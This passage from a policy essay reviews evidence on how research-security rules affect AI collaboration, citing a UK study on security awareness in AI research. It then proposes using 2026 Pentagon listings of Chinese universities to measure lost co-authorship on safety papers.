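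### What is known about AI

Some of this research includes AI, but none of it isolates the rules' effect on AI collaboration, let alone on AI safety. Stoff and colleagues name AI as one of several sensitive fields in their sample, and the Select Committee's complaint about the University of Washington includes AI papers. Neither distinguishes papers on controlling drones from papers on making chatbots more truthful.

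The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, led a study with Cardiff academics that DIGIT's *UK’s AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds* describes as the first of its kind to focus specifically on AI. According to Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), the study warns that hostile states see British AI research as a particularly attractive target and finds that awareness of the risks varies across universities. Researchers also have little incentive to follow the government's guidance. The study covers awareness and compliance, so it can't show whether the guidance has prevented any leaks or stopped any useful projects.

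The Pentagon's July 2026 listings allow a better test because they cover Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong but not Peking University or Tsinghua's computer scientists. All four universities publish with American AI researchers. If the number of safety papers Americans co-write with the two newly listed universities fell over the next few years while the number with the other two held steady, the listing would be the most likely cause. Because of publication delays, a clear result is unlikely before 2028, and there may be too few safety papers to show anything but a large change. The test would also measure only lost collaboration. Judging whether the listing had prevented any harm would require finding out what the missing projects would have been.
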